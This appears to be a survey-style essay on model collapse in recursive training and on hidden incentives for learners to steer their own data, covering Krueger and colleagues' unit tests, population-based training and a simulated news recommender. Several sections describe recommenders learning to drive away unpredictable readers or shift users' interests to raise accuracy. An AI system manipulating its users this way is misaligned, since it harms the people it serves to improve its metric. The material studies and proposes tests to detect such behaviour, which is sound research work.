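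The main measure was perplexity on real WikiText-2 articles held out of training. It was 115 before any fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on real articles. When later rounds used no original data, perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points. When each round included a random 10% of the original data, it worsened only slightly. The comparison is imperfect because training used five passes over the data per round without original data and ten with it.

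The set-up also makes it hard to tell how much of the loss came from finite samples. The prompts were always human text, which kept the outputs tied to real topics. But the models wrote with a five-way beam search, which tracks the five most probable continuations at each step and therefore favours likely text.

Shumailov and colleagues also used the model trained on real articles to score what later models wrote. Later generations produced more passages that this model considered highly probable, along with some that it would practically never have written. Many outputs were repetitive, like the list of jackrabbits. To check whether repetition was causing the decline, the researchers penalised repeated phrases during generation. This made the models worse, doubling perplexity compared with the original.

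Le reran the experiment in 2026 without human prompts and with ordinary sampling at temperature 1. Perplexity on human text rose from 47 to 102 over ten rounds, and 59% of the rare words remained. Drawing words at random by frequency would have left only 33%, so rare words must have been coming back from another source. That source was probably Meta's original model, because every round started again from its weights (its learned parameters), which already contained knowledge of rare words.

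To test this, Le used abstracts of research papers written after Meta had trained OPT, with 30% newly drawn human text in each round. Some chains restarted from Meta's weights every round, while others continued from the previous round's weights. On rare words, the restarting chains' loss was 0.48 higher (in natural-log units) than that of a model trained only on human text. For the other chains, the gap was 0.83 and still rising. Experiments that restart from a pre-trained model may therefore understate how fast rare words would disappear without a pre-trained model to restart from.

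Keeping the weights sometimes works better, though. In another of Le's tests, the models had to learn where 2,000 fictional people lived. With 30% fresh text and facts that never changed, the chains that carried their weights forward got 65% of the people right, while the restarting chains got 19%. Meta's model contained no information about these people, so restarting from it erased whatever the chain had learned.

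Alemohammad and colleagues worked with images and trained their models from scratch in each round. They used StyleGAN2, an image generator, on photographs of faces, and a diffusion model, which turns noise into images step by step, on handwritten digits. They compared three loops:

- In the fully synthetic loop, each model after the first trained only on images from earlier models.
- In the synthetic augmentation loop, it trained on such images plus the same set of real images every time.
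- In the fresh data loop, it trained on such images plus newly drawn real ones.

The experiments used three measures. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the whole set of generated images with the real set, and a higher value is worse. Precision measures how realistic the generated images are, and recall measures how much of the variety in the real images the generated images cover.

In the fully synthetic loop, precision, recall and FID all got worse. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the faces became stronger with each generation, and by the tenth generation the digits were illegible. When the sampler favoured typical images, precision improved but recall fell even faster, and FID still got worse. The digits stayed legible but had hardly any variety. In the loops that Alemohammad and colleagues tested, adding a fixed set of real images slowed the decline, and adding enough fresh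 real images prevented it.

### Eight definitions of collapse

Whether an experiment counts as model collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, some of which did not state the definition they used. In the table below, the first three definitions concern error on real data, the fifth concerns the value of additional data, and the others concern changes in the shape of the distribution.

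| Definition | What has to happen | A result that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic rise in error | Error on real data rises quickly and severely | Depends on a threshold that papers often leave out |
| Any rise in error | Error on real data is higher than after training on real data alone | OPT-125M's perplexity, StyleGAN2's FID |
| Diverging error | Error on real data grows without limit | The normal distribution with the unbiased variance estimate |
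| Collapsing variance | The spread of outputs tends to zero | The same normal distribution |
| Changed scaling law | Performance no longer improves with more data in the way it does for real data | None of the experiments above tested this |
| Lost or merged modes | Whole clusters of real data disappear or blur together | Handwritten digits merging into one cluster |
| Lost tails | Rare real cases disappear | Rare words in Le's trigram chains |
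| Hallucinated data | Outputs appear that the real distribution would not produce | OPT-125M's highly improbable passages |

These differences have caused disagreements. When StyleGAN2 trained on a mixture of real and synthetic images, its FID doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues counted this as a failure because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same graph and said the models had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

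The OPT-125M experiment is just as ambiguous. In the 2023 preprint version that Schaeffer and colleagues examined, perplexity rose, then fell, and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They argue that this doesn't show diverging error, lost modes or lost tails. The experiment does show hallucinated data, because later models wrote passages that the first model would not have written.

Their most useful example is about the normal distribution. Shumailov and colleagues prove that, with the unbiased variance estimate, the expected distance between the model and the real distribution grows without limit while the variance goes to zero. It is natural to read this as saying that the loss of variance causes the growing distance. Schaeffer and colleagues show that it doesn't. The squared distance, for a single variable, is

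(μ_*T* − μ_0)² + (σ_*T* − σ_0)²

where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, and the subscripts mark round *T* and the real data. If the real variance is 1, the expected value of the first part is *T*/*n*, which grows forever. The expected value of the second part never exceeds 2. After 1,000 rounds of 100 samples, the wandering mean therefore contributes 10 and the change in spread at most 2.

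A chain's error can diverge without its distribution narrowing. If each model estimates only the mean, and the variance stays fixed at 1, the tails never get thinner, but the expected squared error still grows as *T*/*n*. If each model also estimates the variance, a typical chain's mean eventually stops moving because the variance shrinks toward zero. The average distance still goes to infinity because of the rare chains whose variance grows without bound. A proof of diverging error is therefore not evidence that a particular system is losing its rare cases.

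After choosing a definition, researchers still have to decide what to count, because counting a whole category can miss the loss of its most typical members. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained an image generator on pictures of clothing and accessories, using a mixture of real images and generated ones with added noise. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the outputs as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their share in the reference data. The noise had pushed other items across the classifier's boundary into the bag category and had made the bags themselves less typical.

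### Language and code models in 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have found that some of the degradation comes from details of the training pipeline. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, fine-tuned StableLM-2-1.6B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, on its own text for three rounds. In one run, they used the same seed (the number that starts the random number generator) in every round, and the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15. Another run differed only in using a new seed each round, and the share ended at about 0.95.

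The cause was how vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, handled the random seed. It picks each token by giving every token in the vocabulary a random number and choosing the one with the highest ratio of probability to random number. When a batch of prompts shares one seed, every prompt gets the same random numbers, so the same words tend to be chosen at the same position in unrelated texts. Fine-tuning makes those words more probable, and if the next round uses the same seed, their ratios lead by a larger margin. After three rounds, a single phrase appeared in every sample. Giving each prompt its own seed kept the share of unique sequences at 0.999.

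This may affect published results. Liu and Han examined data that Kazdan and colleagues released from a collapse experiment with Gemma-2-27B, a larger model from Google. In one iteration, three quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times each, about as many copies as a shared seed would produce from a batch of 64 identical prompts. Liu and Han do not say how much this changed the study's results. But when a language model starts repeating itself within a few rounds, the sampler is easy to rule out before attributing the repetition to accumulated errors.

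Self-training still degraded models when they used separate seeds. Five of the eight models that Liu and Han tested drifted slowly, and their perplexity, measured by a separate model, GPT-2-large, ended between a third higher and about twice as high as at the start. The other three became incoherent within three rounds. One of them, Granite-3.3-2B, produced jumbled words, then strings of brackets and punctuation. Its share of unique sequences stayed near 1 throughout because each nonsense sequence was different.

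Code models can lose accuracy quickly too. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, had models write programs, fine-tuned them on 5,000 of these and repeated this five times. Their main measures were the shares of problems that a model solved on its first attempt in two sets of programming exercises. On one of them, HumanEval+, the results without any filtering were:

| Model | Before | After five rounds |
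|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1% | 7.3% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% |

All four also ended below their starting points with every filter the researchers tested. These results meet the "any rise in error" definition, but they don't show whether rare kinds of program disappeared.

In theory, a model that copied its predecessor perfectly would write correct programs exactly as often, even though some of the programs it trained on were faulty. The drop must therefore come from imperfect copying, from sampling settings that changed the mix of programs, or from differences between the training prompts and the test exercises. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

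How fast a chain degrades also depends on the human text it starts from. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) divided tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs into 800 clusters and ran two chains of 20 generations on each, using models with one to two billion parameters. Each round added new human text and generated text to a growing pool, and generated text made up either an eighth or a quarter of each addition. They had a larger language model rate the quality of the outputs, and they also measured semantic diversity, or how much the outputs differed in meaning.

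Chains tended to degrade more when the human texts used a wider range of words. This was the most consistent predictor, statistically significant in 11 of 18 regressions. Longer texts and texts whose meanings formed a single bell-shaped cluster also went with larger losses. High-quality texts and texts with more varied meanings went with smaller losses. Vocabulary may matter because a wider range of words includes more rare words that sampling can lose. But Kovač and colleagues measured quality and meaning, not lost words, and their regressions don't establish causes.

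The share of synthetic text also mattered, but its effect varied by dataset. On one set of tweets, chains barely changed when a sixteenth of the added text was synthetic. They got worse as the share rose to a half, and the losses levelled off beyond that. On Wikipedia paragraphs, the largest drops came at intermediate shares.

Kovač and colleagues also trained models on a mix of tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs, and found that the properties of one kind of text mostly didn't affect the outputs of another. Only 3 of the 21 statistically significant effects were between different kinds of text. A model of this size could therefore keep writing good encyclopedia paragraphs while its social media posts get worse, and testing only one of the two wouldn't reveal the difference.

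## How a learner gains an incentive to shape its inputs

In the chains of models described so far, no model gained anything by changing its successor's data. A news site's recommender can gain from changing its audience, and whether it learns to do so depends on both its score and its training method. Krueger and colleagues used small experiments to show that adding an outer loop to training can change what a learner does, even when its loss or reward stays the same.

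### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued

If the readers who split their clicks between politics and sport left the news site, the recommender's accuracy would rise from 70% to 90%, so it has an incentive to drive them away. It would have no such incentive if those readers were as predictable as the others, or if its recommendations didn't affect who came back.

The incentive is revealed, not hidden, if the recommender would learn to drive readers away more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. The recommender pursues the incentive if it actually does drive them away more often than chance. It may not pursue a revealed incentive, perhaps because it is hard to predict which articles put people off, or because changing readers' tastes raises accuracy more.

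The incentive normally stays hidden when a recommender is myopic, meaning that it learns only from its latest guess. If it shows a sport reader an irritating article about politics and the reader never returns, it later predicts the remaining readers more accurately, but its updates don't credit the article for that gain. They follow only the first part of the gradient.

The site may drive readers away by accident even when the incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues point out that having no incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them. A recommender with an incentive to preserve preferences would do better by keeping readers away from good arguments that might change their minds.

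Developers often hide incentives on purpose. For example, they keep the test set out of training because a model could score better by memorising the answers. Hiding an incentive without knowing it is dangerous, because a harmless-looking change to the training method can then reveal it. In the abstract of their 2019 workshop paper, Krueger and colleagues wrote that meta-learning (using one learning process to tune another) can "create a hidden incentive". The 2020 paper more accurately describes meta-learning as revealing an incentive that was already present, since the learner would have scored better all along by steering its inputs.

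It is hard to tell from a complex system's behaviour whether an incentive is hidden. A recommender that doesn't steer might have no way to learn steering, or steering might be too difficult for it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive that its training reveals.

### A prediction problem with a shortcut

In the supervised test, the learner receives no inputs and predicts two numbers at every step. The second number, *y*₂, always comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The first, *y*₁, also has mean 0, but its variance depends on a hidden state set by the learner's previous prediction for *y*₂. If that prediction was above 0.5, the variance is zero, so *y*₁ is exactly 0. Otherwise the variance is σ².

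The loss is squared error, so the best prediction for the current step is always 0 for both numbers. Predicting just above 0.5 for *y*₂ adds about 0.5² = 0.25 to the expected loss now and saves σ² at the next step. The average losses per step, adding the two errors, are:

| Predictions for *y*₁ and *y*₂ | Error on *y*₁ | Error on *y*₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0, every time | σ² | 1 | σ² + 1 |
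| 0 and just above 0.5, every time | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Steering therefore lowers the learner's average loss over time whenever σ² is above 0.25. If σ² is 1, the average loss falls from 2 to 1.25, even though the learner is worse at predicting *y*₂ and no better at predicting *y*₁ in the state where *y*₁ varies.

The plain learner stores its two predictions as parameters and adjusts them by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Its previous prediction has already determined the current state, so the gradient doesn't reflect how a prediction can lower later loss by changing the state. The expected slope of the loss with respect to the prediction for *y*₂ is twice that prediction, so the average update always moves the prediction back towards 0.

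Adding the second part of the gradient wouldn't help much here. The saving comes all at once when the prediction crosses 0.5, so a small change elsewhere doesn't affect it. An outer loop that compares whole learners by their results can work without a slope, as long as some learner ends up on the other side of 0.5.

### A prisoner's dilemma against the agent's own past

The second test uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its actions. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would earn more if both cooperated. In Krueger and colleagues' version, the other player is the agent's own previous action:

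| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the present reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that cooperates with probability *p* at every step receives an average reward of (*p* − 1)/2 per step, so it does best in the long run by always cooperating. An agent that considers only the present reward should always defect.

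An agent passes this test by defecting. Cooperation represents steering, because the agent gives up some present reward to put its environment into a better state. A developer of a myopic agent wants to know that it won't do this.

The agent can't see its previous action. Its policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting, and it learns by REINFORCE, which makes an action more likely when a higher reward follows it. The discount factor, which sets how much weight later rewards get, is 0. In the split from the performative-prediction literature, raising *p* changes the present reward at a rate of −1/2 and the reward that comes through the changed state at a rate of +1. With a discount factor of 0, REINFORCE follows only the effect on the present reward.

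Krueger and colleagues also varied how cooperating affects immediate reward. When cooperating leaves immediate reward unchanged or increases it, a cooperative agent isn't giving anything up. These variants are baselines for distinguishing a real preference for future reward from chance or poor optimisation.

### Adding an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues used population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners in parallel, as the outer loop. After a fixed interval of steps, PBT ranks the learners, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. In the unit tests, PBT ranked learners only by their loss or reward on the last step of the interval. Each learner's own loss or reward function stayed the same.

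The plain learners passed both tests, almost never pursuing the incentive. Large populations trained with PBT often failed, with predictions for *y*₂ rising in the first test and agents cooperating in the second.

The experiments used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. Larger populations failed more often because they were more likely to contain an unusual learner that did well by steering, and PBT then copied that learner. PBT changes settings at random but doesn't directly change the learned parameters, so such learners have to come from lucky starting values or noise in training.

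Shorter intervals also led to more failures, because they gave ordinary training less time to push each learner back towards predicting 0 or defecting before the next round of copying. Longer intervals didn't make PBT count more rewards, since it used only the reward from the last step.

Krueger and colleagues conclude that a performance metric specifies only the goal, and that the choice of learning algorithm partly determines how the learner pursues it. They propose two ways the outer loop could be revealing the incentive, and test each with a control experiment.

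### Credit over longer spans

The more obvious way to create this incentive is to score a learner on its combined results over several steps. To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with a second REINFORCE process, which adjusted the agent's parameters to maximise its total reward over the last *T* steps. The inner process still had a discount of 0. Agents cooperated when *T* was greater than 1 but not when it was 1.

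This follows from the reward table. Cooperating throughout a window of *T* steps reduces reward by *T*/2 and adds *T* − 1, because the benefit of the last cooperative action arrives after the window ends. The net change is −1/2 at *T* = 1, 0 at *T* = 2, and +4 at *T* = 10. A longer window includes more of the benefit, but the outer loop then makes fewer updates for the same number of steps.

Even a simple algorithm can reveal the incentive this way. A recommender trained on each reader's total clicks over a month gets credit for changes in that reader's habits. So does a language model trained on user feedback that arrives after its earlier answers have changed what the user wants.

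### Correlation between policy and state

PBT also failed the tests at an interval of 1, when it ranked learners after every step by the reward from that step alone. Credit for rewards over a longer span therefore can't explain this failure.

Krueger and colleagues attribute these failures to a correlation between an agent's present and past actions. An agent's policy changes slowly, so an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago and is in the better state as a result. Steady cooperators earn 0 and steady defectors earn −1/2. Ranking agents by present reward therefore favours cooperators, even though each of them would earn more in the present step by defecting.

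A small example shows how this can keep cooperation going. Five agents all cooperate and earn 0, with no inner training and an interval of 1. One of them switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so PBT copies it over another agent. At the next step the copy also earns 1/2, because the last action in its own environment was cooperative, while the original defector earns −1/2. One step later both defectors earn −1/2, which is less than the three remaining cooperators earn, so PBT starts replacing the defectors. Within a few more steps all five agents are cooperating again.

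The control experiment for correlation had no outer loop. It used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. With a discount of 0, this estimate is the average reward that has followed the action. The agent chose the action with the higher estimate 90% of the time and a random action otherwise.

If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would learn to defect. But an agent that usually repeats its last action mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, or defects after defecting, which earns −1/2. While it is cooperating, an occasional random defection earns 1/2 and raises its estimate of the value of defecting. Once that estimate exceeds its estimate for cooperating, the agent defects several times in a row, earns −1/2 each time, and soon goes back to cooperating.

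In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time, and its estimates for cooperating and defecting both stayed near −0.07. Each estimate is an average of past rewards, so the agent's overall average must also have been about −0.07. Solving (*p* − 1)/2 = −0.07 gives a cooperation rate of 86%, which fits the 80–90% that Krueger and colleagues observed in the failing runs they plotted. In the other 20 runs, the agent learned to defect, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

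These failures occurred only with a special starting point. The researchers gave each agent one invented memory, in which it defected after a defection and earned −1/2, and set its previous action to "cooperate" at the start. Without this setup, the agent always learned to defect. Q-learning with a discount of 0 can therefore fail, but the experiment doesn't show that it usually does.

It also matters that the agent cannot see its previous action. If it could, it could keep separate estimates for the two rows of the reward table, and defecting is better by 1/2 in both. For the same reason, a recommender that knows the current make-up of its audience may be less vulnerable to the correlation problem, though it could still steer its audience if it were scored over a longer period.

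### Theory behind the Q-learning failures

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) studies agents whose rewards depend directly on their policy as well as on their actions. One example is a recommender system. Someone may want to watch a cat video but skip it because they know their recommendations would soon be full of cats, so the success of a recommendation depends on how the recommender generally behaves.

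Bell and colleagues' main example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box and leave a visible $1,000 behind. In their version for learning agents, taking one box earns 0 or 10, and taking both earns 5 or 15. The higher reward in each pair becomes more likely the more often the agent's policy takes one box. Adding 1 to every reward in the prisoner's-dilemma table and then multiplying by 10 gives the same four numbers. The only difference is that in the prisoner's dilemma, the agent's previous action plays the predictor's role.

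Bell and colleagues prove that an agent that learns action values can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, meaning one that only takes actions with the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. The proof assumes that the agent keeps exploring but eventually almost always picks the action with the highest estimated value. In the prisoner's-dilemma test, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating under any fixed policy, so only constant defection is ratifiable, and an agent that meets the proof's assumptions can't settle on cooperation. But it may never settle at all, and the share of time it spends on each action can be stable even while its policy keeps changing. The failing Q-learning runs look like this, although the proof doesn't cover them because their exploration rate stayed at 10%.

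Economists have found a similar pattern while studying whether pricing algorithms can collude. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) analysed two Q-learners playing a prisoner's dilemma with no memory of past play. Each player has $2 and can pay it into a pool, which grows by a factor *g* between 1 and 2 and is then split equally. A player always earns more by keeping the money, but at high values of *g* the simulated learners paid in most of the time.

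The cause was that each learner rarely updated its estimate for the action it wasn't currently choosing. Both learners tended to start defecting at about the same time, found that joint defection paid badly, and returned to cooperation, whose estimate still reflected the earlier good results. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that, for learners with identical starting estimates, this can persist if the exploration rate is below

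1 − √((2 − *g*)/*g*)

The discount factor doesn't appear in this formula, so making the learners myopic doesn't remove the effect. Below the threshold, the starting estimates determine whether the learners end up cooperating or defecting.

This is a two-player game, but its numbers fit the unit test surprisingly well. In the unit test, a learner gains twice as much from the other side's cooperation as it loses by cooperating itself, and the same is true of the pool game when *g* is 4/3. At that value, the threshold is 29% exploration, well above the 10% that Krueger and colleagues used. Converted to the unit test's rewards, Banchio and Mantegazza's formulas predict estimates of about −0.05 and cooperation about 90% of the time, close to the results of the failing runs. The match isn't exact, partly because their learners give recent rewards a fixed weight, while those in the unit test average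 over their whole history.

It is less clear how long such cooperation lasts. Krueger and colleagues still saw it when they extended their runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, but they had no proof that it was permanent. Their agents average over all past rewards, so each new reward changes the estimates less than the one before. The longer runs are therefore weaker evidence of lasting cooperation than they seem.

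In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Xu and Zhao prove that when two Q-learners keep exploring at a low rate in a class of pricing games and prisoner's dilemmas, only the competitive outcome lasts in the long run. The time needed to reach it grows extremely fast with the discount factor, and they note that many simulations find no lasting collusion when the discount factor is small. That suggests myopic learners with a fixed learning rate might return to defecting fairly soon. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) likewise describes the state in which both actions have equal estimated values as an artifact of agents having no memory.

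### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then tested PBT in a toy model of a news site, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step the simulation draws a user, the recommender chooses an article type for the top position, and the user clicks on something according to their interests. Showing an article type always increases that user type's interest in it. It also changes the user type's loyalty in proportion to their interest in the article. Loyalty determines how often users of that type visit.

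The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks. The researchers ran 20 trials with PBT and 20 without, using matching random seeds. Each trial had 20 learners. Every learner had its own copy of the site, and all the copies started with the same users. Every 10 steps, PBT replaced the least accurate learners with copies of the most accurate ones. It did not change the training settings.

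With PBT, accuracy rose faster and reached a higher level. The mix of users also changed faster, as measured by the KL divergence (how far one distribution is from another). Users' interests changed faster and more overall, as measured by the angle between each user type's initial and current interests.

This shift is built into the simulation, so the finding is that PBT increased it. A user type that visits 100 times and has an average interest of 0.5 in what it sees gains 1.5 in loyalty, which multiplies its chance of visiting by about 4.5 relative to a type whose loyalty hasn't changed. It then visits more and gains loyalty faster, so one type usually took over within a few hundred steps.

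Higher accuracy could also explain the increase in drift, without any selection for drift, because a more accurate recommender shows people more articles they like and so raises their loyalty faster. Krueger and colleagues addressed this by comparing learners at the same accuracy. Those trained with PBT had caused more change in both users and interests when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. They suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. The comparison makes that plausible, but it can't fully separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of selection, because a narrower audience also raises accuracy in this simulation.

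The pattern held across a range of settings as long as users started roughly evenly mixed and loyalty changed faster than interests. The researchers conjecture that when interests change too quickly, the outer loop can't benefit from the drift because the learners must keep relearning what each user type likes.

Model collapse can't explain any of these results, because none of the experiments trained a model on data that a model had generated. The targets in the first test came from fixed normal distributions, the rewards in the second from a table, and the clicks in the third from simulated users. PBT copied parameters from one learner to another, but no learner trained on another's outputs.

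### From toy environments to real recommenders

No direct replication of these tests seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The unit tests show that a training method can reveal an incentive when steering is easy to find and its benefit is large. In a real recommender, the effect of steering may be small and hard to separate from everything else that affects readers. But real sites have a lot of data. If clicks were independent, a million of them would be enough to measure an accuracy of 70% with a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points. Even a slight gain from losing unpredictable readers could then decide which version a team keeps.

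PBT also has unusually direct control because it selects among the learned parameters themselves, many times in a single training run. A more ordinary outer loop, which just chooses settings such as the learning rate or network size, can favour steering only if some settings happen to produce more of it.

The news site is simulated, so its assumptions may not hold on real sites. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a study of feedback loops in online shopping, notes this limitation of simulations, and adds that experiments on real users have short observation windows and depend on what platforms allow.

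One such experiment shows how a recommender can change its users' behaviour without any reward for doing so. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that showed people "sleep reminders" to reduce late-night use. Late-night use instead rose by 14.75%, and the effect lasted for weeks after the campaign. Their explanation is that the reminders revealed a strong demand for the promoted content, the recommender updated on this behaviour, and its new recommendations kept people watching. Ordinary retraining on the latest data is enough to produce this effect, so the result is evidence of a feedback loop, not of a revealed incentive.

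Many recommenders are still fairly myopic. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a common industry practice of predicting which item a user will briefly engage with and then showing it. But companies are increasingly crediting recommendations for what users do over longer periods. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards that Pinterest deployed for deeper engagement within a session and for users taking up new interests. In A/B tests, these rewards improved engagement and retention. Here the developers want the system to influence what users do later, so the incentive is part of the stated objective.

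Outer loops are also becoming more automated. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a YouTube system in which language-model agents propose changes to the recommender's optimiser, architecture and reward function. One agent generates candidate changes and scores them on logged data. Another runs once a day and decides which of them to try on live users, based partly on metrics that take days or weeks to arrive. *RecHarness* (2026) lists three other recent systems in which language-model agents develop recommenders in a closed loop.

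Wang and colleagues write YouTube's problem as two nested optimisations. The inner one fits parameters θ to logged data under a configuration Φ, which includes the reward function. The outer one looks for the configuration whose trained model gives the best live metrics:

Φ* = the Φ that maximises *M*(θ*(Φ))

*M* is measured on users who have already responded to the candidate, so both parts of the gradient affect the outer optimisation. This optimisation has more freedom than PBT had in the toy experiments, because the agents can write new reward functions, but it tests far fewer candidates on live users than PBT could test on simulated ones. The agents' instructions limit how far some metrics may move. Wang and colleagues report several successful launches, judged by live metrics, but those metrics would improve whether the recommender suited its users better or changed their habits.

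## Testing which of the two problems a system has

To find out why a system's metrics or outputs have changed, a team has to change one part of the loop and hold the rest fixed. Tests that need only stored data are a sensible place to start, before those that need extra training runs or live users. Some of these tests come from published studies. Others follow from how the two problems work, but no published study has tried them as diagnostics.

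### Score the model on frozen human data

Before the loop begins, the team sets aside a test set of human data. After each round, it scores the new model on this set and on the loop's latest data, using the same metric for both. This compares Risk(θ, D₀), where D₀ is the distribution before the loop, with Risk(θ, D(θ)). Collapse experiments routinely use held-out human data, and comparing the two scores to look for steering extends that practice.

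Collapse raises the loss on the human data, D₀. Steering lowers the loss on the data inside the loop, D(θ), and may leave the loss on D₀ unchanged. A lower loss on D(θ) is not enough to diagnose steering, because a collapsing model also produces data that are easier to predict. For example, if a normal distribution's variance shrinks from 1 to 0.37 and its mean stays the same, its average negative log-probability falls by about 0.5 on its own samples and rises by about 0.35 on D₀. The most informative result is a lower loss on D(θ) with no change on D₀, which counts against collapse.

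Good validation performance after one round of training on synthetic text is weak evidence that a system is free of model collapse. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a large-scale study, found that one such round does not necessarily worsen validation performance. Most of the benefits came from rephrased human text. Textbook-style generated text led to notably higher loss on some kinds of text, especially when the training set was small. *SIGMA* (2026), in its review of collapse diagnostics, also points out that average scores can miss a loss of variety.

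A single chain of models can also do well or badly by luck, and running hundreds of chains takes a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues estimate the risk of failure with less compute. They count a chain as failed if, after six rounds, the most typical members of a rare group have less than half their real share of the output. They fit many single-generation models to training sets with different numbers of rare examples, then combine the results with exact sampling probabilities to forecast all six rounds. In one setting, with 128 training examples per round, they forecast that 25.6% of chains would fail, and 26.4% of the actual chains did. Across nine types of generator, the average error was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points. For a tenth type, it was 16.4 points, because that generator drifted over several rounds in a way that single-generation fits didn't capture.

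Frozen data also go out of date. A news model may do worse on articles from 2021 because it has learned about 2026. A new sample of human data from people outside the loop helps identify such cases. If the loss has risen on the old sample but not on the new one, the model has probably adapted to changes in the world.

### Replay the data to a learner that cannot influence them

For the replay control, the team records the deployed learner's training data, then trains a passive learner on the recording. The passive learner has the same architecture and loss and receives the same batches in the same order, but its outputs affect nothing.

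*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) lists five things that an automated decision can feed back into: who appears in the data, what those people are like, what the system measures about them, their outcomes, and the data used to retrain the model. In replay, the passive learner trains on data recorded from the active learner, so its own decisions can't affect any of the five. The recording still contains the active learner's influence, so replay doesn't remove the shift in the data.

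If the problem is collapse, the passive learner should degrade about as much as the active one, because both train on the same generated examples, which lack the same rare cases. If the problem is steering, the behaviour that causes the shift should disappear in the passive learner. For example, on a recording of Krueger and colleagues' prediction test, the steering prediction would raise the present loss without lowering the later loss, so even population-based training should stop favouring it.

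This reasoning works for a learner that scores its own predictions against recorded outcomes, but not for an agent that learns the value of actions from recorded rewards. Such an agent could learn to steer from the recording alone, because the recording still contains the later rewards that steering earned and any correlation between the active agent's actions and the state of its environment.

Replay can also make an agent worse for a reason unrelated to either problem. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of agents on Atari games. Only the active agent in each pair played to collect data, and both agents trained on the same batches. The passive agent generally failed to learn to play well. After 100 million steps, the two agents rated different actions as best in more than 75% of states, averaged over 57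 games. Even a passive agent that began as a copy of a trained one quickly got worse in all but the easiest games.

Ostrovski and colleagues trace most of this to gaps in the data. The active agent rarely takes some actions, so the recording contains few examples of them. The passive agent misjudges those actions and can't try them to correct its mistakes. When 10–20% of its training data came from its own play, the performance gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it vanished. But the passive agent then no longer works as a control, because it can influence its data again. It's better to score it only on its predictions for the recorded data. In a related experiment, networks that learned to predict returns had low error on the recorded data and failed only when their estimates were used to choose actions.

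### Switch the outer loop on and off

The most direct published test for a revealed incentive comes from Krueger and colleagues' experiments. The test is to train the system with and without the outer loop, or to shorten the period over which a learner gets credit for results, while keeping the environment, the inner loss and the share of generated data the same. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* lists a weak starting model and a high share of generated data as things that speed up collapse, so both need to match across runs. The sampling temperature should also match. Turning off the outer loop should then weaken steering but have little effect on collapse.

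Removing an outer loop also removes useful tuning, and the resulting drop in accuracy can change how much the data shift, so Krueger and colleagues compared learners at equal accuracy. A cleaner control would keep the outer loop running but score every candidate on the same recorded data. The loop could still select good predictors, but no candidate could improve its score by changing the data.

A learner may also keep steering its future data with the outer loop off or the credit horizon cut to one step, because correlations between its policy and its environment can still reveal the incentive to do so.

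With live users, the two versions can contaminate each other. Suppose half a site's readers get a recommender chosen by an outer loop, the other half get one without it, and both recommenders retrain on everyone's clicks. Changes in the first group's habits then affect what the second group sees, which can hide the difference the team is looking for. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. They found evidence of it in a large experiment that promoted recent content in some countries. Among the countries without the promotion, engagement with recent content was higher in those whose viewing overlapped more with that of the countries with it. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes the same bias.

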